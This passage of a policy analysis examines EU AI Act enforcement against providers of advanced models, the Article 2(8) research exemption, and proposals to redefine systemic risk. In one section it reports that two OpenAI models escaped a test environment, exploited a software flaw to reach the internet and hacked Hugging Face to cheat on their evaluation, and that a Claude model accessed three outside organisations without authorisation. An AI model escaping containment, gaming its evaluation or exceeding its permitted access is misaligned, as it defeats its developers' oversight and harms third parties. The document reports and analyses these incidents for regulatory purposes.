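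The Commission can also fine a provider for obstructing it. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough by itself. So is giving misleading information, denying access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure under Article 93. A company that lied about its training compute could therefore face a fine even if its model was below the threshold. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

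### The first requests for information

The requests of 24 August 2026, which Mätzler says were titled "Simple request for information", mainly concerned assessment and safeguards. The additional questions about Article 55 took the models' status as given. The only hint of interest in classification in Mätzler's account is his inference that the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose models and for systemic risk. His firm represents such providers.

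Commissioner Virkkunen described the questions two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. The questions about theft match the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, and the others relate to evaluating the model and assessing and mitigating its risks. None of the questions would help the Commission much in finding a model that a provider had failed to notify it about.

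Virkkunen said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about their copyright duties, which do not depend on systemic-risk status.

Later reports do not fully agree about who received which questions. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, says the August requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, with questions about copyright following later. Euractiv's version is probably more reliable on this point, since it appeared the same week and relied on an interview about the requests. It also fits what Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October, that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models (summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human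 direction’*, 2026). The Reuters report also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but the limit in Article 101 is 3%.

Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to respond. The wording of Article 101 is stricter, since it allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

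The most serious cases so far arose from testing incidents in the summer of 2026. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

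On 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers had to get their advanced models under control. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, quotes him as saying that the Commission could evaluate models, demand mitigation and "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall them. Articles 92 and 93 give the Commission these powers.

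Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, Constantin reports, citing Euronews. Gaps in voluntary documents alone would not justify a compliance evaluation under Article 92(1)(a), which requires that information requested under Article 91 be insufficient. The AI Office could still evaluate the models to investigate systemic risks if the models have systemic-risk status.

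The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and whether people can still monitor advanced models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These may be the October requests or a later round, but in either case they concern Article 55 rather than classification.

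Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report, whose unnamed sources say the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under Article 101 or requested measures under Article 93.

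#### The research exemption

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, a provider could not breach Article 55 through careless testing of an unreleased model, even if that model attacked a hospital.

The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks from a model's development. The word "development" would have little purpose if the Act ignored everything before release. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle, which is also the position in the Guidelines. One way to reconcile the provisions is to leave research unregulated but require a provider that releases a model to have assessed the risks of developing it. This works less well for an experimental model that never reaches the market.

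The exemption also covers only testing "prior to" a model's release, so the Commission's case would be easier if the models involved were already available in the EU. KIberblick reports that the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available there. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase poorly describes an accidental escape from a closed environment.

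Timing is another difficulty, because both incidents appear to have happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Article 55 already applied, but a fine based only on earlier conduct would invite a legal challenge. The Commission would probably be safer relying on failures that continued after 2 August, which may be one reason to ask what the companies have changed since then.

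### Checking what providers report

No public report appears to describe a case like Company A's. Unnotified models may still exist, since they are harder to discover than a publicised hack. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up complaint and whistleblower tools. An employee who knows the size of a training run may be the Office's best source.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the think tank The Future Society and other signatories urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about both compute and evaluation results. They argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves. An auditor with access to a company's computing records can check the 3.6 × 10²⁵ figure with fairly simple arithmetic, but checking a cyber assessment may take specialists weeks.

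The Commission has few such specialists. Stan puts the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports 40 people working on AI safety across the whole office. Outside experts can help, but the AI Office will probably have to examine a few assessments closely and accept most of the others on the provider's evidence.

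## Should the law separate covered models from systemic risk?

Many of the difficulties so far come from the requirement in Article 3(65) that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. This requirement makes the test for which models the Act covers part of the test for which risks their providers must assess. Hacker and colleagues call this a conceptual error. They want the Act to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and to state separately, as a policy choice, which models the duties in Article 55 apply to.

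### The proposal

Hacker and colleagues would keep two elements of the current definition of systemic risk: significant harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and the potential to spread at scale along the value chain. They would drop the link to high-impact capabilities and, in a future revision, the requirement that the risk affect the Union market. They would presumably also drop the reference to reach, since it only explains how a market impact can arise.

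The Act would then list thresholds for the models it covers. Hacker and colleagues suggest a minimum amount of training compute, a minimum benchmark score, release after a certain date, or company size. Such thresholds can give companies legal certainty, spare small firms a disproportionate burden and let the regulator focus on the most likely sources of harm. They can serve these aims even if models below the thresholds can also cause harm.

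Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) draw a distinction in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that gives this view some support. A law can aim to reduce risk, or it can use risk to decide how strictly to regulate. They argue that the Act does both, and that its risk levels also reflect the burden of regulation on companies and authorities. They write about AI systems, but the distinction fits Articles 55 and 51 well. If burden helps decide which models are covered, a law can leave out a risky model without implying that the model poses no risk.

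Hacker and colleagues argue for separation mainly because weaker models already cause serious harm. They cite image models that produce intimate pictures of people without their consent, and old AI systems in banks that keep failing because of accumulated technical shortcuts. The image models are the better example because the banks' systems may not be general-purpose models.

They also draw on finance, where systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system and depends on how its parts interact. In their framework, AI can cause systemic harm in four ways:

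- Many organisations rely on one model, so its errors turn up everywhere at once.
- Several models fail together, for example because their developers used similar training data.
- A platform's recommendation algorithm amplifies what a model produces.
- An institution such as a police force or a bank builds a model's errors into its decisions.

A model's rank among its competitors matters little to any of these. A mediocre model used by thousands of companies can fail in all of them at once.

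The proposal would lose part of its benefit because Hacker and colleagues describe the covered models as ones that "exhibit systemic risk" and also meet a threshold. A provider would then need to know whether its model presented a systemic risk before it knew whether it had to look for one, and it could avoid the duty by concluding that there was none. Gasiola and colleagues call such behaviour "risk hacking", and warn that companies may classify their own systems too leniently if the law lets them measure the risk themselves. The proposal works better if the thresholds alone decide which models the Act covers.

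### What separation would change

Separating the two would change what providers assess more than which providers have to assess anything. In the recruitment example, the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer have to ask whether weaker models are equally biased. Large-scale discrimination would count as a systemic risk because it is serious and widespread. This would remove the legal basis for much of what critics dislike about the Code's treatment of fundamental rights, although the Code could still omit discrimination from its compulsory list.

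Separating covered models from systemic risk would resolve the case of the customer-service model with 20,000 business users. If lawmakers chose to cover models with very wide reach, its provider would have to assess political bias even though the model lacks frontier capabilities. An ageing model's systemic risks would no longer depend on what its competitors released.

But a provider of a weak image generator would still have no duties under Article 55 unless lawmakers set a threshold low enough to cover the model. Separation would also not bring in ESM3, the protein model, if Chapter V continued to cover only general-purpose models. Both gaps would be easier to see, because lawmakers could no longer attribute them to the meaning of systemic risk.

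Hacker and colleagues do not discuss what would happen to Article 52(2), which lets a provider avoid the systemic-risk classification by showing that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risks. That exception would make little sense if coverage were a policy choice. Lawmakers could replace it with a narrower one for models that exceed the compute threshold but perform poorly. A provider whose capable model turned out to be harmless would still be covered, but its risk assessment could be short.

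### How two other laws do it

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both use one test for coverage and another for risk. The table gives the rules in the DSA and in SB 53 as enacted in September 2025. California may have amended the figures in SB 53 since.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must assess |
|---|---|---|
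| DSA | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (Article 33) | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and well-being (Article 34) |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds |
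| AI Act | Providers of models that match the most advanced ones, or that the Commission designates | Risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models |

The DSA is still in force, and the European Union relied on the DSA's risk assessments in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. A platform with 50 million users must assess discrimination even if every small forum has the same problem. It cannot argue that the risk is not "specific to" very large platforms. A platform with 40 million users does not have to show that it is safe, because it has too few users to be covered.

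SB 53 separates the two questions less completely. It limits its definition of catastrophic risk to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a smaller model cannot pose a catastrophic risk under the law. This causes little trouble, because the definition does not require the harm to come from capabilities that weaker models lack. It covers a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If a covered model could do one of these things on the required scale, the risk counts even if an older model could do the same.

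The California law does leave out some dangers that are not new, since a developer need not count the risk from information that is available in much the same form from public sources other than AI models. This comparison is simpler than the one in Article 3(65) because the developer does not have to choose a weaker model as a baseline. A danger also doesn't drop out of the assessment merely because many AI models now share it.

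These laws suggest that a definition of risk can safely mention the companies or models a law covers. The AI Act causes trouble by requiring a causal link between each risk and a model's lead over others.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA to the AI Act on this point, but they also report complaints that the DSA's open list of risks lacks a core definition, which leaves the meaning of systemic risk to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. SB 53 avoids this problem by using numerical thresholds, but it leaves out harms such as discrimination that build up across many small decisions. If lawmakers removed the specificity requirement from the AI Act, they would still have to decide how serious and widespread a harm must be to count as systemic.

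The difference between the AI Act and the DSA already matters where they overlap. Hacker and colleagues explain that, under recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that embeds a model can generally rely on its DSA assessment unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The Digital Omnibus similarly makes the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" for AI systems within such platforms, though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. Bias in the same model may therefore need an assessment when a very large platform embeds the model, but not when six recruitment companies build on it.

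### The case for keeping the link

The best argument for the present definition is that it directs effort to new dangers. Frontier models may create some that no existing law or institution is ready for, while data protection, equality and consumer law already deal with many older ones. The AI Office has only a few dozen safety specialists. If every covered provider sent it long chapters on hallucinations and energy use, those specialists would have less time for cyber offence and loss of control.

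In the privacy example, this focus may lead the provider to leave out the risk that harms far more people, because that risk is not new. Even if a newer danger deserves more attention, the older one may still deserve some. The law could set priorities differently, for instance by requiring a full assessment of a short list of risks, like the Code's four, and a simpler assessment of the rest.

Defenders of the link could also say that it confines the assessment to risks that model providers can influence. A provider knows what its model can do but often knows little about how a bank or an employer uses it. This is a fair objection to part of the framework Hacker and colleagues propose. If five banks' trading models all sell at once because they learned from similar data, no single provider could have tested for that without access to the other four models.

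Yet whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models is a poor guide to how much their providers can do about it. The provider in the recruitment example is best placed to reduce the model's bias, but that bias may fall outside Article 3(65). Some risks that arise only with the most advanced models depend mostly on what other people do, such as whether hospitals repair their software. It would be better to require providers to assess only the risks they could reasonably discover or reduce.

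A third advantage of the link is that the set of covered models can change as the field advances, without lawmakers having to amend the Act. Older models can in principle leave the stricter regime, whereas SB 53's fixed threshold would eventually cover models well behind the frontier.

In practice, the EU AI Act also relies mainly on a fixed number. More importantly, this argument concerns only which models the Act should cover. Lawmakers could keep "the most advanced models" in Article 51 but stop the phrase from affecting the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Coverage would still follow the frontier, but the meaning of systemic risk would not change with it. Lawmakers would have to decide separately whether providers of dangerous but ageing models should keep their duties, perhaps by letting coverage end only after a Commission decision.

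The link is therefore easier to defend as a way of choosing models than as part of the definition of risk. Removing it from the definition would give providers more to assess, so lawmakers would also need to set a sensible limit on how deeply providers must assess lesser risks.

### What reform would require

Only some of these changes need new legislation:

| Change | Instrument |
|---|---|
| Remove the links to high-impact capabilities or market impact from Article 3(65) | Amendment of the Act |
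| Exempt small companies from Article 55, or make a number of users sufficient for coverage | Amendment of the Act |
| Raise the compute threshold, or add benchmarks for high-impact capabilities | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| Revise the criteria for designation, for example by adding a figure for end-users | Delegated act under Article 52(4) |
| Adopt a looser reading of "specific to", or explain that market impact includes fundamental rights | Revised Guidelines |
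| Require signatories to assess discrimination | Revised Code |

An amendment needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and propose amendments where appropriate. It can propose them earlier if necessary, taking into account technological developments and the effect of AI on fundamental rights. Amending the Act can be quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force by the following July.

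The Commission could use a delegated act to move the line between covered and uncovered models, but not to change what systemic risk means. Delegated acts can change only non-essential parts of a law, and neither Article 51 nor Article 52 gives the Commission power over Article 3, which defines systemic risk. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Articles 51 and 52 runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

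The Guidelines are the easiest text to change. Their threshold for general-purpose models rose tenfold between the consultation draft and the final version, from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. Orrick expects further changes as technology develops. In a revision, the Commission could withdraw the reasoning in paragraph 34, which makes it hard to explain what the provider of a designated model must assess. It could also adopt Hacker and colleagues' suggestion that an impact on the Union market need not be purely economic. However, the Court of Justice could reject a reading that gave the words "specific to" no effect.

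Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes of practice where appropriate (Springlex, 2024). For signatories, adding discrimination to the code's specified risks would have much the same effect as separating covered models from systemic risk, because they would have to assess discrimination without first showing that it is specific to frontier models. But providers that objected could decline to sign the new version and argue that the Act itself requires less. A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than a code, but according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

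As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed any of the changes in the table. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the internal document from February made a review of the compute threshold a priority, but moved the criteria for systemic risk and codes of practice down the Commission's list. It was unclear whether the lower ranking ruled out action in 2026. If the Commission keeps to that order, its first reform will probably change how many models the Act covers without changing the definition of systemic risk.
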